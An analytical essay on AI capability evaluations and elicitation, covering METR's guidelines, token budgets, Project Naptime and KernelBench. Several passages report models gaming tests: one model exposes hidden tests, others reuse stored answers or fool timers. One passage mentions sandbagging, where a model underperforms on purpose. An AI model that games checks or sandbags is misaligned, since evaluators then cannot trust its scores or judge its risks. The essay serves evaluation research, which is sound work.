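# What a Failed Independent Attempt to Beat a Developer's Capability Score Establishes

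## Reported scores and outside attempts to beat them

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and publish some of the scores. Outside teams sometimes test the same model to see whether they can get a higher score. If they succeed, the published score was too low, but it is harder to say what a failed attempt shows. In an invented example, a developer reports that its new model solves 15 of the 50 tasks in a hacking test, or 30%. An outside team with two weeks of access to the model tries to beat that score and solves 14 tasks, or 28%. The developer then writes that independent testing confirmed its result.

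The outside team, working separately, scored 28%, within one task of the developer's 30%, so the developer probably didn't make its number up or get it from a freak run. But the developer wants readers to conclude that the model can't do much better than 30%, and the outsiders' two weeks of work support that only to the extent that they would have found a better score if one was possible. The model may not be able to do better, or the team may have been too small, short of computing budget, or making the same mistakes as the developer. The 28% result doesn't show which.

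Real developers use outside results in a similar way. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the safety document that accompanies the models), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still well below the company's human engineers at AI research. It added that external testing by METR, a non-profit research group that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, "was consistent with this conclusion". That wording is more careful than "confirmed", but a reader still needs to know how hard the testers tried to get better performance from the model.

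### Why a low score can mislead

A capability test is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. METR (2024) listed tasks in an example protocol for such tests that would take a person anywhere from about a minute to 256 hours. One of the hardest requires the model to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers. METR suggested that developers set thresholds in advance and check a model's score against them before deploying it or building a bigger one, so a low score lets a developer go ahead with fewer precautions.

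The same model can get different scores depending on the software used to run it. A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt a hacking task, it needs a scaffold, which some organisations call a harness. This is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps a record of what has happened and lets the model try again. Some scaffolds include compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long task as the record of it grows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises with compaction than without. An evaluator who left it out would therefore have published a lower score for the same model.

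Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some of the techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. Further training (fine-tuning) is another. AISI says the gains can be comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. It also describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. So two competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model, and a team that did well with last year's model may do badly with this year's.

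High and low scores therefore carry different information. A model that solves a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure shows only that it failed with a particular prompt, scaffold and budget. People who might later misuse the model can change all of these. They may also steal the model and retrain it, or there may be a great many users trying different things. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper about its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI criticised earlier evaluations for studying only the released version of a model, when determined attackers can fine-tune it. OpenAI instead fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result.

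A low score is therefore reassuring only if it is close to the model's capability ceiling, which is roughly the best score anyone could get from it within a stated budget and set of permitted modifications. The distance between the two is the elicitation gap. OpenAI accepts a version of this in its playbook, which says that evaluators should present a score as a lower bound, not a measured ceiling, if it is still rising as they spend more. In the invented case, the first thing to ask the developer is whether the score had leveled off at 30% or the developer had just stopped spending.

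### METR's guidelines of March 2024

Evaluators can't observe a model's maximum capability directly, so they need an indirect check on how close they came to it. METR proposed one in its example guidelines for elicitation, published on 15 March 2024. The evaluator has two sets of tasks, a "dev" set to practise on and a test set that produces the score. On the dev set, the evaluator improves the prompts, the scaffold and the model's training until every major type of failure has gone, or until the five biggest have gone and new ones keep turning up. The evaluator then runs the model on the test set, and someone reads every run that fell short of full marks and records why. METR's Beth Barnes said in AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while her group was working on something more like a protocol.

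At the end, the evaluators make two declarations. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, by which METR means that they don't think another team is likely to improve significantly on their test-set score. The second is that their safety margin leaves enough room for what the model might do with more elicitation, scale or time. METR adds that, ideally, someone should assess both declarations afterwards by having another team try to improve the score significantly and by comparing the projections with what the model's successors or later versions achieve.

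The declaration about other teams requires evaluators to vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. The protocol sets the same standard in its question about whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. METR concedes in a footnote that it is hard to be confident that no intervention would produce a dramatic improvement. Evaluators don't have to rule out the possibility that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that yields large gains within a week.

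If the outsiders in the hacking case had reached 45% with an odd trick that nobody had thought of, the developer's score would have been far too low, but its declaration would still have been honest and, read strictly, true. Similarly, when a team tries all the well-known approaches and fails, its failure gives decent support to the declaration but rather little to the claim that 30% is near the ceiling. This difference matters a lot for a model whose weights are about to go public. It may not matter much for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can react if somebody finds the odd trick.

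In the protocol's Q&A, METR gave a rough view of how much a failed attempt shows. If a team at an AI developer works for a month and can't elicit much greater capabilities, that is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. METR cautioned that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, and that general progress with AI agents may later make such gains easy. Its judgement is also about a developer's own staff, who know the model and can retrain it. The outsiders in the invented example had half the time and probably less access, so their failure should count as weaker evidence.

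METR itself didn't put much weight on its 2024 guidelines. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or tested whether failures fall into the types it described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". On the page that introduces the whole collection of resources, METR labels the collection version 0.1 and warns that the method may underestimate or overestimate a model.

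OpenAI gave an assurance similar to the declaration when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR took this as true for the purposes of the assessment and stated that it had not verified it independently. In the 2024 scheme an outside team checks the evaluator's claims, whereas METR was itself the outside team and needed the developer's assurance to know that its own testing wasn't weak.

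### What a challenger looks for

A challenger is a team that tries to beat another team's score with the same model. METR's guidelines sort the reasons a model fails a task, which helps a challenger because some are much easier to fix than others.

- Spurious failures have an easy fix and little to do with underlying ability. For example, a bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the task instructions. Evaluators should repair all of these, even on the test set, or count the run as a success.
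- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. Evaluators should make an honest effort to reduce these on the dev set and let the remaining ones stand.
- Tradeoffs are failures where the fix for one task may do harm on others. A model may check every step so carefully that it uses up its token budget (its allowance of text) before it finishes. Evaluators can patch these on the test set, or work on them beforehand and accept what is left.

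In the hacking case, a sensible challenger starts by looking for spurious failures among the 35 failed tasks. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them, and refusals could easily account for several failures in a hacking test. If the developer missed eight spurious failures, the challenger might beat 30% just by fixing them. If the developer was thorough and only real failures remain, the challenger needs better training methods or much better tools, and has only two weeks.

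For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures looked genuine, but others looked spurious because the tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model didn't have. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the margin of error of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR noted that looking for faults only among failed runs pushes the estimate upwards.

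METR also tried two other scaffolds on the same model, though not on exactly the same tasks. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold the estimated horizon was under an hour. A challenger using only Codex would have fallen far short of METR's figure because of the scaffold, not the model's limits.

Looking through the logs for spurious failures can miss improvements that don't correspond to any visible failure. METR's example is a technique that makes the model reason better in general, which nobody would think of just from reading the logs. A challenger could therefore fix every spurious failure and still miss the most important improvement.

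### Beating, rerunning and reviewing

In an attempt to beat a score, the challenger keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes whatever else the rules allow to get a higher result. That result also has to be valid, which can be hard to establish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. For example, it put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's hidden tests. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when the cheating runs were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A challenger could "beat" a reported score on a test like that merely by being more lenient about cheating.

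A rerun also keeps the developer's prompts, scaffold and budget, and checks whether the same set-up gives the same score. Reruns are useful because, as METR found, results can vary a lot even with identical agents and prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero. METR advises evaluators who need to be 95% confident that a model is below some threshold to repeat the tasks until the confidence interval lies below it, or else to treat the model as above it. But repetition only gives a more precise estimate of what that one set-up scores. If the developer's scaffold cuts off the instructions, it will do so in every rerun, and a thousand reruns would only measure the same 30% more precisely. If the outsiders who scored 28% mostly used the developer's scaffold with a few small changes, their attempt was close to a rerun, and chance could produce a difference of one task out of 50.

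In a review, outsiders read the developer's methods and logs and don't need to run the model. METR's guidelines also provide for a third party to read the test-set transcripts and check that each failed run has an explanation and that the evaluators were entitled to leave it as a failure. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Reviewers may suspect that a scaffold is weak, but nobody knows how many tasks the model failed because of it until somebody builds a better one.

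Developers sometimes have a reason to prefer outside review of their methods to an independent attempt. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that, for gpt-oss, the company asked outsiders to examine its adversarial fine-tuning "rather than repeat similar work", because few groups outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI had limited to changes it could make in 14 business days, and OpenAI altered its final fine-tuning process in response to its assessors' feedback. This was probably a better use of the outsiders' time than a weak attempt of their own. OpenAI was in effect predicting that they would fail for lack of means, and that such a failure would be worth very little as evidence. Outside attempts to beat a developer's score are therefore least likely where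 strong elicitation is most expensive.

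## What the capability ceiling is

To say how far a 30% score lies below the ceiling, one needs a definition of the ceiling that yields a number. Let B be the budget and M the set of permitted methods. A method is a complete way of running the model: the prompt, the scaffold, any further training, the number of tries and the rule for picking an answer from among them. The capability ceiling is then

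C(B, M) = the highest expected score of any method in M that costs no more than B.

The ceiling is an expected score because results from the same method vary between runs. The budget can limit tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), tries, staff time or money. A bigger budget or a wider choice of methods cannot lower the ceiling, because the old methods remain available.

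A model has no single capability ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the limits set for the test. In the invented hacking test, it might be 12% for one short try with no tools, 45% with a command line and a very large token allowance, and 60% if the team may also retrain the model on similar tasks. All three figures could be correct at once, and there is no reason to treat one of them as the model's true capability. Removing the limits doesn't reveal a true figure either, because even a program that types random characters will eventually pass any automatically marked test, so with endless tries every ceiling is 100%.

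Some recent papers use similar definitions. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) estimates a success rate for a stated combination of model, tasks, information, scaffold and budget, "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within limits on work and input. Unlike a measured rate, the ceiling is the best result across many combinations, and nobody can run them all. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound.

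### Hacking scores and token budgets

The budget alone can make a large difference. AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran hacking tasks with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These long runs cost about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60, but a full evaluation needs many of them.

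AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the same model would score about 35% at 100 million tokens and 41% at 200 million. The trend must eventually flatten, since no score can pass 100%, but a developer who stopped at 50 million wouldn't know at what budget that happens.

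In the March tests, the newer models were still improving at the largest budgets, while older models gained less. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on simulated networks, and expected further gains at larger budgets. AISI cautions that its March samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more runs.

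A larger token budget also increases the length of the tasks a model seems able to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, estimates the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's usual 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. In May, AISI had deliberately kept the 2.5 million limit and a simple scaffold, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. That choice is reasonable for comparing models, but it makes the result a poor estimate of any model's ceiling.

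On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the scores of every model that AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the Terminal-Bench test of command-line tasks, found that smaller open models also solved more tasks as their budgets grew, but levelled off at a lower number.

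A flat curve isn't always evidence of a ceiling. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that a turn limit or a timeout can produce an apparent plateau. They used simple, general techniques and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. Even a real plateau shows only that more tokens no longer help with the method in use, and the curve might rise again with another scaffold. METR (2026) points out in a review of ability metrics that if a curve never flattens, the score "at the plateau" has no definite value. Evaluators then have to choose a budget and report it.

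### A success once in 100 tries

Suppose the model in the invented case solves one of its 50 tasks once in 100 tries. Whether it can do that task depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 10% of the time, and an attacker with 100 tries succeeds about 63% of the time. Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries, likewise means little unless the reader knows k.

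The attacker also has to recognise the successful try. A hacker who makes 100 attempts can usually tell which one got into the system, but a patient with 100 different answers to a medical question can't tell which one to believe. METR's review quotes work from 2024 in which the share of problems solved at least once kept growing as the number of samples rose over four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic checker, the common methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred samples. So M should state whether the model, or the person running it, learns when an answer is right. The model did in the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues drew on.

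Low success rates are also hard to measure. One success in 100 tries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that even a model that fails 128 times in a row may have a true success rate of about 2.3%. At that rate, another team with 100 tries would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates models that can no longer do a task from models that still do it on some attempts. A single pass rate does not distinguish between the two. An occasional success matters to an attacker who can keep retrying, but an attacker who would be exposed by the first failed attempt needs a model that succeeds reliably.

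A philosophical account of model capability puts more weight on reliability. On this account, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some conditions, including the prompt, the scaffold and the way of sampling answers. A model counts as trying if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has an inner life. One test is to change the problem. If a model really is looking for a security hole, patching the hole should change its answer, but renaming the variables should not.

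This is close to the idea of a ceiling, because both involve finding conditions that bring out the model's best performance. The notion of trying also explains which results to exclude. A refusal doesn't show inability, because a model that refuses isn't trying. Nor does an answer show ability if the model memorised it or the prompt gave it away. The scoring rule and list of methods for C(B, M) need the same exclusions.

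On the philosophical account, a model that solves a task once in 100 tries probably lacks the capability, although the required reliability can vary with the harm at stake. That one success does count towards the ceiling if the budget covers 100 tries. For a task like breaking into a hospital's network, the ceiling seems the better guide.

### Drawn out or added

Suppose the model fails a task until a team trains it on 500 similar ones. The training may have drawn out a capability the model already had, or it may have taught it a new one. On the philosophical account, the retrained model is a different model, but success after a small amount of training is indirect evidence that the original had the capability, and this evidence gets weaker the more training the team needs.

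Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, gives an example of the "added" end. Even GPT-2, a weak early language model, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Success after training on exactly that task would show very little about what the model could do before training. Evaluators can reduce this problem by training on tasks that differ from the test tasks. But a model that is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) might then do so only on the test tasks, and the training would never correct it.

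Defining a ceiling doesn't require settling whether training draws out a capability or adds it. If M permits training on 500 similar tasks, a success achieved that way counts, and if M permits only prompting, it doesn't. The security risk depends on whether attackers could do the same training. If they can download the weights, the harm to their victims is the same whether the capability was drawn out or added.

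Scaffolds can also add capabilities. Riegler and colleagues planted nine weaknesses in a small program and had a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, look for them inside a pipeline that also had pattern matching, hand-written attack inputs and a crash detector. The full pipeline found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the same model couldn't trigger any of them, though it did point to the right line of code for two. The researchers had improved the pipeline over five versions against these same nine bugs, and they credit almost all of the result to conventional software. If M allows a scaffold like this, the "model's ceiling" mostly reflects the scaffold. Evaluators who permit elaborate scaffolds should therefore also report how well the model does without them.

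A difference in budget can look like a difference in method. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. In its own tests, *Benchmarks as Software* found that most of the gap between scaffolds disappeared when the tasks had a longer time budget. A scaffold that looks far more capable at a fixed budget may just be faster. This is a reason to vary the budget B before crediting the method M, though it doesn't show that more time would also have closed the fourfold gap.

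### Choosing B and M

METR's 2024 guidelines define the ceiling as what a model could do with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement, meaning better prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning after the main training. This definition usefully covers more than the developer happened to try. But "plausible" is a matter of judgement, so two careful teams could accept the definition and still have very different ceilings in mind.

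Clymer's essay for Redwood Research describes what he calls human-bounding elicitation, in which a test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model and tries to get dangerous performance from it. The result is a useful upper bound only if the team is at least as capable as those people, which is judged by comparing labour and skill. In his example, a team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. The same team wouldn't obviously bound what a government's hackers could do, so a developer who worries about governments needs a stronger team and therefore a larger B and M.

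Developers can write this into their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks, by tying the elicitation effort to the resources of particular threat actors. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss followed a similar logic. A single published curve can also cover several kinds of attacker. McFadyen and colleagues note that its high-budget end is informative about well-resourced actors and its low-budget end about people with less money.

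Such a rule is only as definite as its description of the attacker, and frameworks tend to be vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a framework doesn't say whether the attacker is a bored teenager or a criminal gang, nobody can work out B and M from it.

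Stelling and colleagues also point out that better scaffolding can change the threat even when the model stays the same. Suppose someone in 2028 invents a prompt that doubles the score of a model released in 2026. If M contains every possible prompt, the ceiling was always that high and everyone had underestimated it. If M contains only methods known in 2026, the old score may have matched the ceiling at the time, and the ceiling rose later. Both readings are consistent, but nobody in 2026 can test a score with a prompt that hasn't been invented, so in practice M has to be limited to methods known by a given date.

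The same difficulty limits human-bounding elicitation. Clymer thinks a developer probably can't build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". A test team has a fixed number of people and a deadline, while other researchers keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods for as long as the model is in use. He suggests forecasting these improvements or repeating the tests as methods advance. A test team that repeats its work can keep up with lone attackers because both read the same published research.

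Repeating the tests protects people only if the developer can still restrict the model, so it does little for models with public weights. A budget set in dollars also buys more tokens over time because, as AISI notes, token prices are falling.

### The ceiling that a failed attempt can test

Challengers can try only the methods they know and pay only for the runs they can afford, so their failure is evidence about the ceiling for budgets and methods like their own. The strength of that evidence depends on how well they searched, because they may never have tried the best permitted method. The evidence also applies to anyone with a smaller budget and fewer methods, whose ceiling can't be higher, but not to anyone with a larger budget or more methods.

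Suppose the outsiders who scored 28% in the invented case used 5 million tokens per task, changed the prompts and parts of the scaffold, and couldn't retrain the model. Their result is some evidence that a similar team, using the methods of the time, wouldn't get far past 30%. It is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with 50 million tokens per task, since AISI's results suggest that, for a recent model, the larger token budget alone could matter a good deal. It is even weaker evidence about someone who has the weights and can fine-tune them. The developer could fairly write that independent testers failed to beat its score, provided it also gave the token limit, the permitted methods and the date.

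## What one outside success shows

A successful attempt to beat a reported score is much more conclusive than a failed one. If the outsiders in the invented hacking test had solved 23 of the 50 tasks instead of 14, the developer could no longer claim that 30% was about the best anyone could get from its model. That would hold no matter how skilled the outsiders were or how long they had worked, even if ten other teams had failed before them.

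The argument has three premises:

1. The capability ceiling is at least as high as any score that someone validly obtains with a permitted method and within the budget.
2. The challenger used the same model and tasks as the developer, with a permitted method and budget.
3. The challenger's score is higher than the reported one by more than chance.

If all three premises hold, the developer's effort fell short of the ceiling. Apart from random variation, the first premise follows from the definition of the ceiling, so disputes about it are about the word "validly". For example, if the model scored 46% because somebody had left the answers to eight tasks in a file on the test computer, the outsiders have found a flaw in the test and learned nothing about the ceiling. To check the second premise, a reader needs details of the developer's set-up, which developers don't always publish.

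Support for the third premise depends on which tasks each team solved. Suppose the outsiders solved all 15 tasks that the developer did, plus eight more. If the two methods were equally good, each of those eight disagreements would be equally likely to favour either team, and the chance of all eight favouring the outsiders would be 1 in 256. But the outsiders could also reach 23 by solving 13 tasks that the developer failed and failing five that it solved. Luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable to them about once in 20 times, which is much less convincing. A challenger should therefore publish the result for each task as well as the total.

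Luck plays a bigger part when outsiders try many set-ups and report the best one. Suppose they try 20, none better than the developer's, each with a 30% chance of solving any given task. The best of the 20 would still score about 42% on average. The outsiders can correct for this by rerunning their chosen set-up and reporting only the new result.

### Project Naptime

One case meets the premises fairly well. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests from Meta, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave language models short computer-generated programs with security flaws and asked for inputs that would exploit them. They tested models from several companies, so they, not OpenAI, produced the reported scores for GPT-4 Turbo. No model did very well, and they concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

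Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the whole source code and had to reply with a single string that would break the program. It couldn't write out any reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that almost worked. Human security researchers form a guess, test it and revise it, so Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model do the same. Naptime has a tool for looking up parts of the code, a Python interpreter for calculations, a debugger for running the program and inspecting its memory, and an automatic check on whether the attack worked. The model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt.

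Before using Naptime, they reran the original prompt. This was sensible, because a difference in the model version or test software could otherwise have been mistaken for better elicitation. On the buffer overflow tests, in which the model must make a program write past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in the rerun and 0.05 in the original paper. On the other set of tests, "advanced memory corruption", it scored 0.16 both times. They then ran both the original prompt and Naptime with one, ten and twenty tries per task.

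| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original prompt with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption with an easy flaw removed, original prompt with better crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
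| Memory corruption with an easy flaw removed, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand's headline result for the buffer overflow tests was a twentyfold rise, from 0.05 to 1.00, but this compares one try in the original paper with twenty using Naptime. With twenty tries each, the score rises fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00. With one try each, it rises from 0.02 to 0.71. Both of these like-for-like increases are far larger than luck would plausibly produce.

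Equal numbers of tries don't mean equal budgets, because one Naptime try can take up to 16 steps, while one original try is a single answer. Even so, one Naptime try scored 0.71, while twenty single answers scored 0.20. This comparison isn't exact either, because each Naptime step probably used more tokens. A better reason to credit the method is that the original prompt produced only partial solutions, which earned half marks and required only an input of roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected the original prompt to level off at around 0.50 however many tries it got.

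Whether Naptime was a permitted method depends on which claim is being tested. Bhatt and colleagues wrote that they wanted to remain agnostic about how the tested system was built, so the benchmark's purpose didn't rule out tools, though their prompt ruled out reasoning. If the only permitted method is a single answer without reasoning or tools, 0.05 may have been close to the highest achievable score, and Naptime's result doesn't count against it. But their conclusion was about real-world attack and defence, where attackers have debuggers, and Naptime's result undermined the evidence for that conclusion. Meta's next version of the tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), acknowledged that its benchmark used zero-shot prompting (a question with no worked examples) and that Naptime had shown tools and scaffolding could improve the results.

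One attempt in the same experiment nearly failed. With twenty tries on the buffer overflow tests, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. A team that tested only this model might have concluded that 0.19 was close to the model's best possible score.

Glazunov and Brand had a simpler explanation. Like the original prompt, theirs never told the model that it needed to exploit a vulnerability, and this seemed, from the logs, to hold back the smaller models. When they added one sentence saying so, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at twenty tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo. So a skilled team with a good scaffold nearly missed a large improvement in some models because its prompt lacked one sentence.

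### Changes to the test itself

The memory corruption results are less impressive. The headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. But Glazunov and Brand's own table lists GPT-4 Turbo's score in the original paper as 0.16, not 0.24, which may be another model's score. Their baseline was therefore higher than it needed to be, but the comparison has two bigger problems.

Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes memory errors reliably cause a crash, to the test so that they wouldn't miss successful attacks. With the original prompt, this change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score at one try from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime then raised it only to 0.36. Someone who compared 0.16 with 0.36 would credit Naptime with an improvement that came mostly from better detection. Glazunov and Brand avoided this mistake by also running the original prompt on the modified test. Gemini 1.5 Pro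 scored slightly lower at one try with Naptime than without it, 0.26 against 0.28, and Naptime helped it only with more tries.

The second problem was an accidental shortcut. Many of the generated programs contained a function that crashed when it received an unexpected character, so a model could pass the task without finding the intended flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, Naptime's score at twenty tries fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and the original prompt's score fell from 0.42 to 0.32. The gain from Naptime therefore shrank from 0.34 to 0.23.

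The shortcut inflated both scores, so comparing each method with itself before and after the repair is fairer than correcting only one score. A challenger who finds a fault in a test should repair it and rerun both set-ups. If the developer won't rerun its own, the challenger can at least follow the developer's published method, as Glazunov and Brand did.

### What Naptime showed about Meta's own models

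Meta also used these tests on its own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 did no better on CyberSecEval 2's exploitation challenges than commonly used security tools without a language model. Stein-Perlman (2025) criticised Meta in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* for very poor elicitation on some of its cyber tests. He wrote that other researchers had redone the tests and raised performance on one set from 5% to 100%.

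Those figures come from Naptime, which tested two OpenAI models and two Google models but none of Meta's. The second premise therefore fails if the conclusion is about Llama 3. Naptime gives good reason to suspect that Llama 3 would also have done better with tools, but not to say by how much. At twenty tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.02 to 0.99. Stein-Perlman's criticism of Meta's reasoning is still fair, because Meta relied on a low score from a method that had badly underestimated other models and hadn't shown that Llama 3 was an exception.

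### Sonnet 3.6 and the missing details

Stein-Perlman also describes two different scores for a model usually called Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR's RE-Bench is a small set of machine-learning tasks meant to measure how well AI agents can do a day of research engineering. On part of it, Anthropic reported 0.21 for the model, while METR had earlier got 0.51. METR therefore wasn't trying to beat Anthropic's score, but the argument works in either order. If the two scores are comparable, Anthropic reached less than half of what the model could do.

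Anthropic stated that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores". Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows there may have been a good reason. Anthropic's wording doesn't show whether he is right. The two teams could have differed in time limits, hardware, number of tries or how they turned results into a score, and only some of these differences would amount to weak elicitation.

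Scoring choices can produce gaps of this size. In another of Stein-Perlman's examples, Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72, without any new prompt or tool. If METR's figure allowed several attempts and Anthropic's allowed one, the difference between 0.21 and 0.51 might be mostly due to the number of attempts.

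So the RE-Bench result is not a proven success, because no outsider can check the second premise. It still puts pressure on Anthropic to explain the gap between its score and METR's. Anthropic's newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 on the same tasks, only 0.03 more than its predecessor. If even a third of the gap came from elicitation, that third would be more than three times as large as the apparent improvement between the two models.

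These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page converts METR's later runs to passes and failures and lists a success rate of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Speedups on KernelBench

A kernel is a small, low-level program that runs one of an AI model's calculations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. KernelBench tests whether a model can turn a working but slow kernel into a faster one that produces the same output. The original KernelBench paper combined the best results from several companies' models and found an average speedup of only 1.05, a 5% gain. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* reports a speedup of 1.81, an 81% gain, from three models in the original work: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

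METR spent about four engineer-weeks on the project. Its scaffold ran eight attempts at a time, tested each one, and started new attempts from the faster solutions found so far. Most models got up to 300 attempts per problem. The models also had documentation for the programming languages they used. METR attributes the improvement mainly to the scaffold and better prompts.

But METR also spent up to $35, while the original authors spent around $1. The comparison doesn't meet the second premise if the question is what the models could do for $1, and the original figure might have been reasonable for that price. For someone who needs faster kernels, though, $35 is a small budget. METR calculated that an optimised kernel from the cheapest suitable model would pay for itself after an average of 27 hours of use. The original authors had also concentrated on whether the code was correct, so they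 weren't necessarily trying to get the largest speedup.

It is harder to judge whether the speedups are valid. METR removed 45 faulty tasks from the 250 it considered. In some, every correct output lay within 0.01 of zero and the checker accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would have run very quickly and passed. METR also discarded 17 solutions whose running time it couldn't measure properly, and one suspiciously fast solution that seemed to have reused the correct answer the reference program had left in memory.

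Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later update from the benchmark's authors, lists further problems that let models get credit without doing the work. Some models call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never use it. Others run their calculations on one queue of the graphics chip while the timer measures another.

Dozens of the original tasks also finished within microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could obscure differences in kernel speed. The lab made these tasks much larger, and one now takes about 530 times as long to run. The lab also recommends checking results against the hardware's physical limits. It calculates that a particular large matrix multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, so any shorter reported time must be a mistake.

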